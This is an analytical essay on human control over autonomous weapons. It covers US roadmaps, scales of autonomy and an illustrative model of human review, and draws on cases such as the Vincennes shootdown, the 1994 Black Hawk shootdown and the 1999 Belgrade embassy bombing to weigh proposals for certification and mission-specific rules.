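The planners wrote that a machine's level of autonomy should "dynamically adjust based on workload and the perceived intent of ...". They called this sliding or flexible autonomy, and engineers also call it adjustable autonomy. The aim was to let operators "work the mission" instead of working the system. For example, an operator searching for a missing patrol could think about where the patrol might be while the drone managed its own fuel and altitude.

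The system has to estimate how busy the operator is, perhaps from the number of unanswered messages, and infer what the operator is trying to achieve. It then takes over some tasks and hands them back when the operator is less busy. Switching modes with Canning's dial, in contrast, did not depend on the machine estimating the operator's workload.

Letting software raise the level of autonomy when an operator is overloaded is sensible for flying, but for weapons it could remove human control when people need it most. For example, one operator might be in charge of four armed drones that normally request approval before they attack. When an ambush begins, all four send requests at once, and the software detects that the operator is overloaded. If it then lets the drones fire without approval, the operator loses the power to refuse during the most confusing minutes of the mission, and may not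 notice the change. In the F/A-18 shootdown, the officer in charge was unaware of a mode even though people had set it. A designer can avoid the problem by letting software adjust the level for navigation and cameras, while only a named person can change it for weapons.

The planners warned that autonomy could lead to "a loss of human attention to vital oversight" where the consequences might be lethal. They also warned that commanders might lose some command over parts of their forces, and that software very good at the problems it was built for may "fail, and fail badly" on a different one. One of their examples was volcanic ash, which nobody can reliably predict at the start of an eruption and which an autonomous aircraft might be unable to avoid. Their remedies included built-in safety measures, tests in which a hostile team tries to provoke bad behaviour, and limits on autonomy in some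 operations so that forces could allow it in others.

This warning is about people's attention, which can lapse even if a force stays at the same level of autonomy. An officer who has approved 200 correct recommendations in a row may hardly look at the next one, even though the system still requires approval. The same roadmap also described future teams of machines that would coordinate "without human oversight" and might fire and manoeuvre faster than remotely controlled ones. The planners had called oversight vital, but they left others to decide how commanders should keep it while gaining that speed.

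### Who decides to fire

The Pentagon published its first roadmap for all unmanned vehicles, the *Unmanned Systems Roadmap 2007-2032*, in 2007. It was under pressure to buy more of these vehicles because Congress had set a goal that a third of the aircraft for striking deep in enemy territory should be unmanned by 2010. The roadmap called arming unmanned vehicles "highly controversial" and recommended a "crawl-walk-run" approach. It said the first armed systems might need a "man in the loop" to ensure positive control, meaning that the vehicle and its weapon do what the operator orders. As confidence in the system's reliability and targeting software grew, "more autonomous operations with weapons may be considered". The roadmap listed the ability to "reliably target the right objective" among the main technical challenges.

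Together, these passages imply a trade-off between human control and the risk of hitting the wrong target, though the planners never stated it. They seem to reason that a person guards against the software's mistakes, so the person becomes less necessary as the software makes fewer of them. This reasoning treats human control as a temporary substitute for accurate software, and it assumes that the person is good at catching mistakes.

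Another passage in the same roadmap undermines that assumption. The planners expected future drones to analyse images on board to save radio capacity. They wrote that the rules for using force would have to evolve to "trust" a drone's text report instead of its video. An operator who reads "enemy truck, two armed men" can approve an attack, but can't check whether the drone mistook fishing rods for guns.

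The *FY2009–2034 Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap*, published in 2009, was more definite. It predicted that many parts of an unmanned system's firing sequence would become fully automatic, but that the decision to fire would remain "under the full control of a human operator" for a significant period. That decision would probably not be automated until people had examined and resolved the concerns about law, rules of engagement and safety. The trade-off is again only implied, since "safety" could cover anything from a mistaken attack to a missile that fails to leave its rail.

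The 2009 planners also proposed using the Pentagon's annual investment in autonomy to measure progress towards machines that can carry out tactical missions independently. An increase in investment does not show whether the machines make fewer mistakes.

The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2013-2038* (2014) asks which activities or functions suit which level of automation, rather than setting out a four-level table in its chapter on autonomy. This is much closer to the approach of Parasuraman and his colleagues. The roadmap is inconsistent, though, because it also treats remote control and autonomy as mutually exclusive for aircraft, which leaves no levels in between. For armed systems, it refers readers to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. It expects operators of future autonomous systems to be able to "monitor, and override if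 necessary" what the weapons are doing, which puts a human on the loop.

They also gave an example in which less human control made a system safer. Most of the Pentagon's unmanned aircraft landed themselves, more accurately and with fewer accidents than when people did more of the work, though a supervisor could still cancel the landing. Runways don't move and aren't disguised, so this proves little about choosing targets, but it shows that the right amount of human control depends on the task. One of their ideas for reducing the danger to civilians from air-launched weapons was a warhead with adjustable explosive power, which would limit the damage from each hit whether a person or a machine had decided to fire.

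Route Fifty's *DOD's roadmap to integrated unmanned systems* (2018) quotes a passage from the 2017–2042 edition about armed machines that use AI and act as a soldier's "wingman or teammate". These machines could perform "the vast majority of the actions" involved in identifying, tracking and prioritizing targets and in assessing the result of an attack, but the operator would keep the decision to engage. In this passage, the planners mention only the risk to the machine's human teammates, which covers attacks on friendly forces but not on civilians. They also complain that a ban on autonomous weapons would "severely limit" the Pentagon's ability to develop and use them.

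Over these ten years the planners kept the decision to fire with a person, at least for the time being, but gave machines more and more of the work leading up to it. A scale that records only who fires would not show this change.

### What replaced the roadmaps

The 2017–2042 edition, in which human-machine collaboration was a main theme, appears to be the last in the series. No single document has replaced it. The armed services now publish their own plans, such as the Navy and Marine Corps' *Unmanned Campaign Framework* of 2021. The Pentagon has also run buying programmes such as Replicator, announced in 2023, which aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years.

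The Pentagon's main policy on firing weapons is still Directive 3000.09, which classifies weapons by whether they can select and engage targets by themselves, rather than ranking vehicles. A drone that lands itself but needs a pilot's approval for each missile is therefore semi-autonomous, however much of its flying is automated. This avoids the main fault of the four-level table, but the directive's categories, like the table's, don't show how good the pilot's information is.

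### Sharkey's five levels

Sharkey also made a scale, but his covers only the operator's part in choosing and approving targets. He adapted it from civilian research on automation.

| Level | What the operator does | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Acceptable, and the ideal |
| 2 | Chooses from a list of targets that a program suggests | Acceptable if the operator has enough time and information to deliberate |
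| 3 | Approves or rejects a target that a program has selected | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Has a limited time to veto a target that a program has selected | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Nothing; a program selects the target and starts the attack | Unacceptable |

Sharkey draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable control within what most armed forces call "human in the loop". Operators at levels 2 and 3 both make the final decision. Of the two, he accepts only level 2, because an operator who has to choose between targets must compare them, while one who receives a single recommendation can just agree. This distinction follows from the evidence on automation bias, and it makes his scale more useful than the roadmap's for judging a system such as Lavender, whose operators, by their own account, worked at level 3.

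The line between levels 2 and 3 is easy to blur. If a program ranks three targets by importance and highlights the first, many tired operators will treat it as a single recommendation. Having a choice of targets also doesn't protect against an outdated record like the one that listed the Minab school as part of a naval base. Sharkey partly deals with this by requiring operators to be fully aware of the situation around the target at the time of the attack, which does more to protect the school than adding targets to the list.

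### The case for abandoning levels

In July 2012, nine months after the four-level table appeared, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, a report by the Pentagon's Defense Science Board, recommended giving up levels of autonomy altogether. The board's task force had reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of levels and found them "not particularly helpful" to designers and even counter-productive.

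One complaint about scales of autonomy was that they direct attention to the computer, when results depend on how the computer and its operator work together. Another was that they suggest engineers can build a type of vehicle to operate at one level for a whole mission. Real systems do many things at once, and a person may be in the loop for some while the computer does others alone. A drone on patrol may steer itself while pointing its camera where an operator directs and waiting for a commander's permission to fire. No single level describes this division of work, which may change within minutes.

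The task force also thought that levels of autonomy had led to bad designs. Developers who used the scale as a plan for progress added individual automatic functions, but didn't build systems that could cope with unexpected events. Forces then needed extra people and training to work around the limits of this technology, which the task force called brittle. More autonomous equipment also failed in new ways, some of which had killed friendly troops. One of its sources for this was a study of Patriot that John Hawley had co-written.

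Instead, the task force proposed examining each design from three points of view. Suppose the Air Force wants to add vehicle-recognition software to a drone.

The *cognitive echelon* view covers everyone in the chain of command whose work will change. The drone's operator might spend fewer hours watching empty roads. The section leader, who plans the mission and coordinates several drones, may have to reassign them each time the software finds something. The commander, who has to understand the wider situation, could receive ten times as many reports. A level of autonomy assigned to the drone would not show that work had moved to the commander.

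The *mission dynamics* view covers how the division of work changes over time. The software may do well while the drone watches a desert road on a clear day. Designers also have to work out who takes over when a dust storm arrives or a vehicle it is watching drives into a crowded market, and whether that person will have enough time to understand what is happening.

The third view covers five trade-offs that often determine how well a system performs after a force starts using it:

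- Software tuned for familiar situations gives more precise results in them, but copes worse with surprises.
- A quick plan saves computing effort, but can commit the force to the wrong plan.
- Spreading decisions across the chain of command lets the people best placed to act do so, but coordination costs more.
- Combining close-up and wide views gives a fuller picture, but can bury people in data and slow them down.
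- Short-term goals can conflict with long-term ones, and cooperation may break down if different people pursue different goals.

The task force warned that designers who make these trade-offs unknowingly can cause "avoidable collateral damage", higher costs and failures that others blame on "human error". This warning links system design to unintended engagements more directly than the 2007 and 2009 roadmaps do, but it attributes the problems to unexamined design choices rather than to too little human control.

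It also thought the armed forces were making too little use of proven autonomous functions such as automatic landing and route planning, partly because the word "autonomy" made some military leaders imagine computers out of control. It tried to reassure them that human operators supervise all autonomous systems "at some level". That is true only if supervision includes the decision to launch, because nobody supervises the radar-hunting drone Harpy after it takes off.

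### What defenders of levels answer

Much of the task force's criticism applies to scales that give a whole vehicle one number. It applies less to the model Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published 12 years earlier, which allows a system to be at several levels at once. The task force itself still described autonomy as a scale, though a continuous one, from a person who makes every decision to a computer that does most things under distant supervision.

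Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, defended the use of levels in *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design* (2018). She argued that designers have to decide how much of each function to automate, whether or not they call the result a level, and that research shows this decision affects how well people perform.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, combined the results of 18 experiments. More automation generally improved performance when the machine worked properly. When it failed, people who had relied on more automation tended to do worse and to know less about what was going on. This harm was most likely when the machine selected actions as well as analysing information. Sharkey draws a similar line between a program that offers several targets and one that picks the target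 itself.

This trade-off may not apply to trained crews. Jamieson and Skraaning reported in 2020 that they did not find it when they tested licensed operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator. Professionals who know their plant may be better at keeping track of what the automation is doing than the volunteers usually studied. A missile-defence crew might resemble those operators, but a crew with as little training as the Patriot crews of 2003 might be more like the volunteers.

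Levels are also easier to write into rules than the task force's framework, which is much better for designing a weapon than for regulating one. A commander can order that no drone may fire without a person's approval, and an investigator can later check whether anyone disobeyed, but nobody could enforce an order to strike a good balance between efficiency and thoroughness. For a rule to be enforceable, the level has to apply to one function, such as selecting a target, rather than to the whole aircraft.

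## Does more human control mean fewer unintended targets?

People who think of autonomy as a single scale usually assume that more of it lets a force act faster and use more weapons per operator, but also leads to more attacks on the wrong targets. The roadmaps implied this trade-off without offering evidence for it. If the assumption is right, a force that wants to spare civilians and its own troops should keep autonomy as low as the fighting allows.

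More human control may not always mean fewer unintended targets, because people also find targets themselves and sometimes misread correct output from a machine. The assumption that it does is most plausible when a machine proposes targets and a person checks them.

### A model with invented numbers

Suppose a machine nominates targets and some of its nominations are wrong. A person who reviews them can stop an attack but can't add one. Two sums then describe the result:

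- Wrong attacks = wrong nominations × the share of them that the person fails to stop.
- Valid attacks lost = valid nominations × the share that the person refuses by mistake or answers too late.

All the figures in this example are invented. The machine nominates 1,000 targets, of which 950 are valid and 50 are wrong. An officer who has to approve each attack stops 60% of the wrong ones and loses 10% of the valid ones. An officer who can only veto has less time and stops 30% of the wrong ones and 2% of the valid ones. The first row of the table shows the result, and the other rows show how it changes with the officer's situation.

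| Situation | Approval | Veto | No human |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer has time and separate information | 20 wrong, 95 lost | 35 wrong, 19 lost | 50 wrong, 0 lost |
| 40 of the 50 errors come from a record that the officer also uses | 44 wrong, 95 lost | 47 wrong, 19 lost | 50 wrong, 0 lost |
| Too many nominations; the officer reaches only 60% of them | 12 wrong, 437 lost | 41 wrong, 11 lost | 50 wrong, 0 lost |
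| Too many nominations; the approving officer rushes through them all | 45 wrong, 10 lost | 41 wrong, 11 lost | 50 wrong, 0 lost |

The assumption holds in the first row. It can hardly fail if the machine's nominations stay the same, because a reviewer who only removes attacks from a list can't increase the number of wrong ones. How much the reviewer helps varies, and so do the drawbacks of the review.

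In the second row, the officer sees no error in 40 of the wrong nominations because the officer's own source contains the same mistake. Requiring approval now prevents 6 wrong attacks instead of 30, and still prevents 95 valid ones. Giving the software a second source might work better. If that cut the wrong nominations to 40, the improved weapon would make fewer wrong attacks without a reviewer than the old one makes with one.

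When nominations arrive faster than anyone can examine them, the unexamined ones expire under approval but go ahead under a veto. Letting 40% expire reduces wrong attacks to 12, though the officer's judgement contributes little to this, and 437 valid attacks are also lost. Few commanders would accept that. An officer under pressure is more likely to speed up, as the officers who worked with Lavender said they did. In the last row, the approving officer glances at every nomination and stops only 10% of the wrong ones. Approval then produces more wrong attacks than a veto, because the supervising officer can let some nominations through unexamined and look properly at the rest.

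So far the model assigns no harm to losing a valid attack. That is roughly right if the target is a warehouse that will still be there tomorrow, but not if it is a missile heading for a ship with 300 people aboard. With the figures in the first row, requiring approval does the least harm only if a wrong attack is more than about five times as bad as a lost valid one. The veto does the least harm if a wrong attack is between 1.3 and five times as bad, and having no human does the least harm below 1.3.

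Better software makes fewer mistakes, but the officer may also catch a smaller share of them. In a meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues found that people who rely on more automation tend to cope worse when it fails. Suppose an improved machine makes only 10 wrong nominations, and the officer, who now rarely sees a mistake, stops only one. That leaves nine wrong attacks, still far fewer than 20, but the officer has contributed almost nothing. If Jamieson and Skraaning's result for nuclear plant operators also holds for trained officers, they might still stop 60% of the wrong nominations, which would leave four wrong attacks.

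Adding a human reviewer can also increase the number of unintended targets attacked, because engineers who expect someone to check might let the software nominate more doubtful targets. If wrong nominations rise from 50 to 150 and the reviewer stops 60% of them, 60 are still attacked, compared with 50 if the stricter software had acted alone.

### The Vincennes and the airliner

The model leaves out cases where people start a wrong attack even though the machine's data are right. On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Iranian fighters also used the Bandar Abbas airport. About seven minutes after takeoff, the cruiser shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people aboard.

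The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) sets out the differences between the data the ship recorded on tape and what the crew said.

| | What the ship's system recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | About 12,900 feet at launch, and climbing throughout | 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | About 385 knots | 445 knots |
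| Identification signal | Only the type that any aircraft can send | Also a military type, with a code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |

The military signal probably came from an aircraft on the ground. An operator had pointed his identification equipment at the airport as the airliner took off and left it there for almost 90 seconds. The equipment did not follow the airliner automatically, so it kept receiving signals from the airfield.

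The altitude reports are harder to explain. One sailor kept calling out that the aircraft was descending and eventually shouted it, although his own display should have shown it climbing. The air-defence officer passed this on to the captain without checking the read-out on his own console. Navy medical staff suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of what is happening unconsciously bend new information to fit. The figure of 7,800 feet was the airliner's actual altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell.

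The captain had under four minutes from the first warning, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. One officer stood up and said the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand to show he had heard.

The investigators thought the captain "might not have engaged" if he had relied on the ship's system alone. This is strong evidence against the idea that more human involvement always helps, but Aegis might still have fired on the airliner in automatic mode. It could not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and an unidentified aircraft that flew straight at the ship and ignored radio warnings might well have met the crew's rules for firing. The senior officers who reviewed the report disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General Crist, who led Central Command, thought it "may have been pivotal", while Admiral Crowe, the chairman of the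 Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it would have settled the matter.

In *The Fog of War*, the Navy's own historian, Cox (2018), puts part of the blame on the computer. In Cox's account, the captain asked about the airliner by its original track number, 4474, but the system had given it a new number and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet descending towards its carrier. He therefore got an accurate answer about the wrong aircraft. The 1988 investigators had suggested that the error came from stress, or from a sailor who confused range with altitude. If Cox is right, the ship's system contributed to the error even though its data were correct.

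The captain of the USS Sides, a frigate with a less capable radar, correctly decided that the same aircraft was no threat. Cox writes that the captain took it for an airliner but did not say so because he assumed that the Vincennes had better information.

### The Black Hawks

The Vincennes crew were short of time and under fire, but the two US F-15 pilots who shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq on 14 April 1994 faced neither pressure. All 26 people aboard died, including American, British, French and Turkish officers.

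The fighters were checking a no-fly zone for Iraqi aircraft. Their radars found two helicopters, and the pilots sent electronic queries but got no consistent reply. The president of the Air Force's accident board blamed the Black Hawks for using the wrong code. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by Congress's auditors, called that conclusion an error. A later Air Force analysis found that the pilots should have received a reply to some of the queries whatever code the helicopters were using, and it could not explain why they hadn't.

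An AWACS radar aircraft was controlling the flights that day. Its crew knew that Black Hawks had entered the zone and had electronic information about friendly aircraft near the place the pilots described. The pilots twice reported unknown contacts, but nobody told them about the friendly aircraft. The helicopter crews were on another radio frequency and heard none of the conversation.

Each pilot then flew past once to look, too fast and too far away to have much chance of seeing the markings. The leader mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi Hinds, which carry weapons on their stub wings, where these Black Hawks had fuel tanks. He asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman could not identify the helicopters but did not say so. The leader fired, then told the wingman to fire.

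The machines failed only by providing no answer, and people then judged the unknown aircraft to be enemies. Officials told GAO that the helicopters threatened nobody and that the pilots had no reason to hurry. The rules also required the pilots to report an unknown aircraft to a commander aboard the AWACS, who had the authority to stop them, but they didn't report it. One official thought that rivalry with F-16 pilots may have made them too eager to shoot.

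The leader, wingman, controller and commander could each have caught the mistake, but each relied on somebody else to object. The wingman said nothing, so the leader's guess stood, and the AWACS crew's silence made it look as if no friendly aircraft were nearby. If each of the four missed one mistake in ten and their misses were independent, a mistake would get past all of them only once in 10,000 times. Their misses were not independent, so having four people involved gave less protection than that figure suggests.

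### The Chinese embassy

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft dropped satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The planners, who had weeks to prepare, meant to hit the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency about 300 metres away.

CIA director George Tenet explained the mistake to Congress in the *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999). The agency had a street address for the headquarters but needed coordinates, and none of its three maps showed the building. An intelligence officer estimated the position with a method that soldiers learn for finding distant points on land. The method gives only an approximate location and is unsuitable for aiming bombs. Officials reviewed the target at three CIA meetings, but nobody asked how the officer had located it.

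Military staff then checked the coordinates against databases. One entry was based on the same information as the coordinates, so it was bound to match. Staff also looked for embassies, hospitals and schools nearby and found none, because every database still placed the embassy where it had been before 1996, some four miles away. Nobody consulted the American officials who had visited the new building and knew where it was. Satellite images showed no flags or seals on the building.

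One officer did have doubts about the target, which he had come across by chance. He remembered that the headquarters was a block away and telephoned the task force in Naples three days before the attack. He called again on the day of the attack and learned that the aircraft was on its way. The people he spoke to thought he meant that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate target.

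China did not accept this account and suspected a deliberate attack, in which case the bombing was not an unintended engagement. Time's *How Spooks Botched Belgrade Bombing* called the account "a little well, goofy". If Tenet was right, the bombing is an example of the second row in the model, with several reviews that all used the same wrong record, and it closely resembles what reportedly happened at the school in Minab 27 years later. The guidance system worked correctly in Belgrade, and a more autonomous bomb would have hit the same building unless someone had programmed it to recognise an embassy.

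### Judging by results

Famous disasters can't show how often human control works, because investigators rarely report on attacks that an alert officer called off. A list of disasters therefore makes people look less reliable than they are.

Larry Lewis, the former government adviser on civilian harm, used broader figures in a 2018 paper for the non-profit research organisation CNA. About half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan came from troops targeting civilians they mistook for fighters. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, friendly fire caused 19 of the 109 American casualties, or 17%.

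One of his examples is from Kunar, in eastern Afghanistan, where soldiers at an outpost had come under attack every day for a week. In May 2011 they saw four people digging on a ridge that attackers had used before. None wore a headscarf, so the soldiers thought they were men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung across the back. The commander approved an attack. The people on the ridge were girls cutting grass with sickles and carrying it in their headscarves. The attack killed one girl and wounded four.

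More time and better cameras did not reliably help either. Lewis cites a study that found drones in Afghanistan caused civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of crewed aircraft. He blames the way forces used them, including long chains of command that relayed information badly. In Uruzgan in 2010, a drone crew watched three vehicles for hours. Analysts looking at the same video had reported children, but their report never reached the ground troops who made the decision to attack. Helicopters then fired on the vehicles, causing 23 civilian casualties. The helicopter pilots stopped firing when they noticed brightly coloured clothes, which Afghan women often wear, and this may have prevented more casualties.

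Lewis concluded that states should focus on reducing unintended engagements by whatever means worked, rather than on whether a person must make the final decision to fire. UN talks on autonomous weapons had concentrated on the latter. He wanted states to compare how often autonomous and other weapons cause unintended engagements. If autonomous weapons did so less often, the law of war might require their use, because it obliges attackers to take feasible precautions when choosing weapons.

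He did not want to remove people from the decision. From 2009 the NATO-led force in Afghanistan put more effort into learning what normal life looked like in an area, and it positioned snipers in advance so that troops would need artillery and bombs less often. Civilian casualties fell, with no apparent harm to the missions or to the force's own troops. These changes improved human judgement by letting people exercise it earlier, in calmer conditions. A scale that records only who fires would not show that improvement.

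Judging weapons by their results is right in principle but hard to do honestly. It requires a count of the dead, which armed forces often don't keep. It also requires comparing similar tasks, because a weapon that hunts submarines will have a better record than infantry in a town, even if its software is poor. The same caution applies to Lewis's figure for drones, which he limits to that time and setting. A force that waits for results also learns from them only after it has killed people. Lewis proposes starting in places with few civilians, such as under water, and moving to harder ones only after learning from the easier ones.

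### Certifying the weapon before it is used

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, wants the proof in advance. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she uses the Black Hawks and the embassy to argue that "meaningful human control" is often an illusion. A pilot who bombs coordinates that others chose is busy flying and watching for enemy missiles, and cannot judge whether the building is the right one. She thinks a person has the most control over such a target when giving final approval, days or weeks earlier, and that a Tomahawk cruise missile can then hit it more accurately than the pilot could.

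For moving targets, however, Cummings thought that people were error-prone but software was worse, because the image recognition of 2019 could fail on something as simple as a school bus lying on its side. Even so, she opposes a ban on autonomous weapons and would require two certifications. A senior person would certify that the target is lawful and under what conditions. Separately, the manufacturer and the armed force would prove through rigorous tests that the weapon identifies such targets better than people would in similar circumstances. If a weapon ever passed, she thinks commanders would have a duty to use it. She also wants to end American arms makers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

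David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who commanded the no-fly zone some time after the Black Hawks went down there, is more optimistic. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, he points out that software doesn't suffer from stress, hunger or lack of sleep, and that an uncrewed aircraft can circle until the target is confirmed. His argument fits what went wrong aboard the Vincennes. But he argues from the nature of the machines, not from measured error rates, and Cummings's tests would be needed to find out whether he is right.

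To be 95% confident that a weapon makes no more than one wrong attack in 1,000, for example, testers would need about 3,000 realistic engagements without a single mistake. They might have to start again after a software update or a change in enemy tactics, such as parking rocket launchers under bus shelters. Image recognition has improved greatly since 2019, but it is still hard to prove how it will behave in an unfamiliar war.

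"Better than a person" may also be too low a standard. Suppose a person working alone misidentifies 6% of targets and a machine misidentifies 4%. The machine meets the standard, but if a reviewer with time and separate information can stop half of its mistakes, the two together get only 2% wrong. Where there is time for a review, the machine alone should have to be more accurate than the machine and reviewer together.

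Certifying the weapon would not have prevented the embassy strike, because the bomb worked as its makers promised. Cummings accepts this, but replies that it is at least clear then who was accountable for choosing the target. The first certification she proposes depends on the same reviews and databases that failed in 1999.

### The same mistake a thousand times

Scharre worried that copies of one program can all fail together, a danger that an average error rate doesn't show. If 1,000 officers each face a similar scene, and each has an independent 5% chance of getting it wrong, about 50 will make a wrong attack, and the number will rarely be below 35 or above 65. If 1,000 copies of one program face that kind of scene instead, and there is a 5% chance that the program misreads it, the average is still 50 wrong attacks, but there is a 95% chance of none and a 5% chance of 1,000.

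An enemy can make this worse, because the 5% figure applies to scenes that no one has arranged to fool the program. Someone who discovers which pattern of paint or heat fools it can reproduce that pattern next to a hospital or on top of a decoy. Every copy of the program will then respond in the same way, whereas a single trick usually won't fool 1,000 officers.

Engineers can correct an identical error in every copy of a program at once, whereas each new human crew has to learn what the last one learned, and may not. Whether this advantage outweighs the danger of a shared fault depends on how fast the weapons attack and how soon someone notices. If 1,000 drones share a fault and each attacks once an hour, they will make about 100 wrong attacks if they are grounded after six minutes and 24,000 if they are grounded after a day, assuming they have enough ammunition. A person who watches results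 across the fleet may therefore prevent more harm than a person who watches each drone.

People are also less independent of one another than in the example. The Patriot crews of 2003 had all learned the same drills, and the staff who checked the embassy's coordinates all trusted the same databases.

### Someone to answer for it

Some people would keep a human making the decision even if machines made fewer mistakes. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes commanding a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a battle, radio intercepts and reports from his snipers and machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in. He authorized them to fire, but they engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

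Ramos thinks software might have helped him by pointing out contradictions in the reports. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but he would not let a machine decide in close combat on the ground. He thinks the problem there is judgement, which more data and computing power won't solve. His own case fits that view poorly, since his judgement failed, but it better supports his other concern because there was no doubt about who had decided.

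A human decision makes it possible to hold someone responsible, but superiors must also be willing to do so, and their record has been weak. After the Vincennes shootdown, the investigators recommended no disciplinary action, and the defense secretary withdrew the one letter of censure that a general had issued. The captain later received a medal for his tour of duty. After the Black Hawk shootdown, commanders had 14 officers investigated. A court martial tried one and acquitted him, and the two pilots received letters of reprimand and a three-year ban from flying duties.

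People can still be held responsible when nobody approves individual attacks. A force can name who certified the weapon, who wrote its rules for firing and who sent it out. They are less directly linked to any particular death than a pilot is, and because there are many of them, each can blame the others. But this also happened when people approved the target in the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. So many people contributed to the mistake that CIA director George Tenet told Congress it was not the fault of any one person or organisation.

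Anyone who values human decisions for their own sake has to say how many extra wrong attacks they would accept to keep them. Many people would accept a few more mistakes if a commander had to explain each one. A large number would be much harder to justify to the victims' families, and no armed force has published the error rates that would show how large the number is.

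## Human-machine partnership, which matches control to the mission

The value of human review depends heavily on the reviewer's time and information, so a rule that gives every weapon's operator the same role requires too much control in some places and too little in others. Proposals for human-machine partnership try to avoid this by having people and machines share an engagement, each doing the parts they do better. The person's share depends on the weapon, the mission and the place. For example, a computer can track 30 incoming objects at once without tiring, while a commander knows whether the army will need a bridge next week.

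Many governments accept that human control should vary with the mission. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, argued that less human involvement can suit Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot because machines hit incoming missiles faster and more accurately than human gunners. Human Rights Watch (2025) notes that the talks have since examined "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Deciding how much control each context requires is harder. In *Policy Guidance Autonomy in Defence Systems*, the product of a NATO-led project, Kuptel and Williams (2014) listed factors to consider, such as the type of decision, the surroundings and the risk if the machine is wrong, but did not say how much control any combination of them requires.

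### Partnership, teaming and collaboration

In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, a 2019 report for a group of scholars who campaign for limits on military robots, Amoroso and Tamburrini use "partnership" to mean a division of authority over choosing and attacking targets. The main task is to settle which decisions only a person may make. The report criticizes other proposals for trying to "capture optimal partnership with one formula".

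US Army researchers use "partnership" to describe work at headquarters. In *"New" Challenges for Future C2*, Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025) describe "Soldier-machine partnerships" in which software would help commanders and their staff plan by quickly generating many possible courses of action. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (2024) treats partnership as a core principle for designing such software.

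"Teaming" usually refers to soldiers and machines working side by side. The British Ministry of Defence used it as the title of a 2018 concept note, which Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) cites. "Collaboration" is even vaguer. NATO (2026) uses "human machine collaboration" when describing its digital strategy, which is about sharing and using data.

The origin of "intelligent partnership" is unclear. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, lists it with "meaningful human control" as a name for the idea that people should control or interact with autonomous weapons, and adds that nobody agrees on what such terms mean. Kuptel and Williams's guidance does not use the phrase. NATO's revised AI strategy uses the term "human-machine teaming", but none of these terms specifies whether an operator can stop an attack.

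### The if-then rules

Amoroso and Tamburrini want human control to catch a weapon's failures before they kill civilians, keep somebody legally answerable, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. They doubt that one formula can do this for every weapon, so they propose if-then rules.

The "if" part describes the mission, where it takes place and how the weapon works. A force has to establish whether it is attacking or defending, whether it knew of the target in advance, and whether the target has people inside. It also needs to know whether civilians or friendly troops are nearby, and whether the weapon loiters, relies on machine learning or operates in a swarm. The "then" part sets the human role, using a slightly modified version of Sharkey's five levels.

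| Use of the weapon | Least human control the rules allow |
|---|---|
| Anything without an agreed exception | A person picks the target, alone or from several that a program suggests |
| A target that planners chose and mapped in advance | A person approves the attack after confirming that nothing relevant has changed |
| People, or objects with people inside, where there are no civilians, as on the high seas or in a desert | A person approves each attack and can check for anyone wounded or surrendering |
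| Purely defensive use against incoming shells and missiles | A person supervises and can stop the weapon |

Loitering, machine learning and swarming move a weapon back towards the first row, because they make its behaviour harder to predict. The rules forbid attacks with no human involvement after activation, unless the area and time are so limited that each choice of target can clearly be traced to a person.

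The high default is the main difference from the American position. The United States expected autonomous functions to become preferable to manual control in more situations as engineers improved them. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules, a better machine may not operate with more autonomy until states agree on an exception for it.

Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules don't require a person to control the weapon until it reaches the target. A homing missile that a pilot has locked on to a tank meets the highest level of human control, even if nobody can recall it. So does a salvo of missiles that divide a particular line of tanks among themselves. The British Brimstone missile is a harder case, because in one mode the operator only marks out an area on the ground and the missile searches it for targets. They would not make an exception for this mode, since the missile chooses the target. The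 original Brimstone had only this mode, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force urgently asked for a version that let a person select the target with a laser.

### A warship and a loitering drone

The table applies the rules to two imaginary cases.

| | Missile defence on a warship | Loitering munition over a town |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | Stop incoming missiles | Attack military vehicles that it finds while searching |
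| Place | Open sea, with no civilian traffic nearby | Streets full of civilians |
| Weapon | Fires by fixed rules at whatever approaches | Circles for two hours and recognizes vehicles with software trained on images |
| Human role | An officer watches and can stop it | An operator picks each target |

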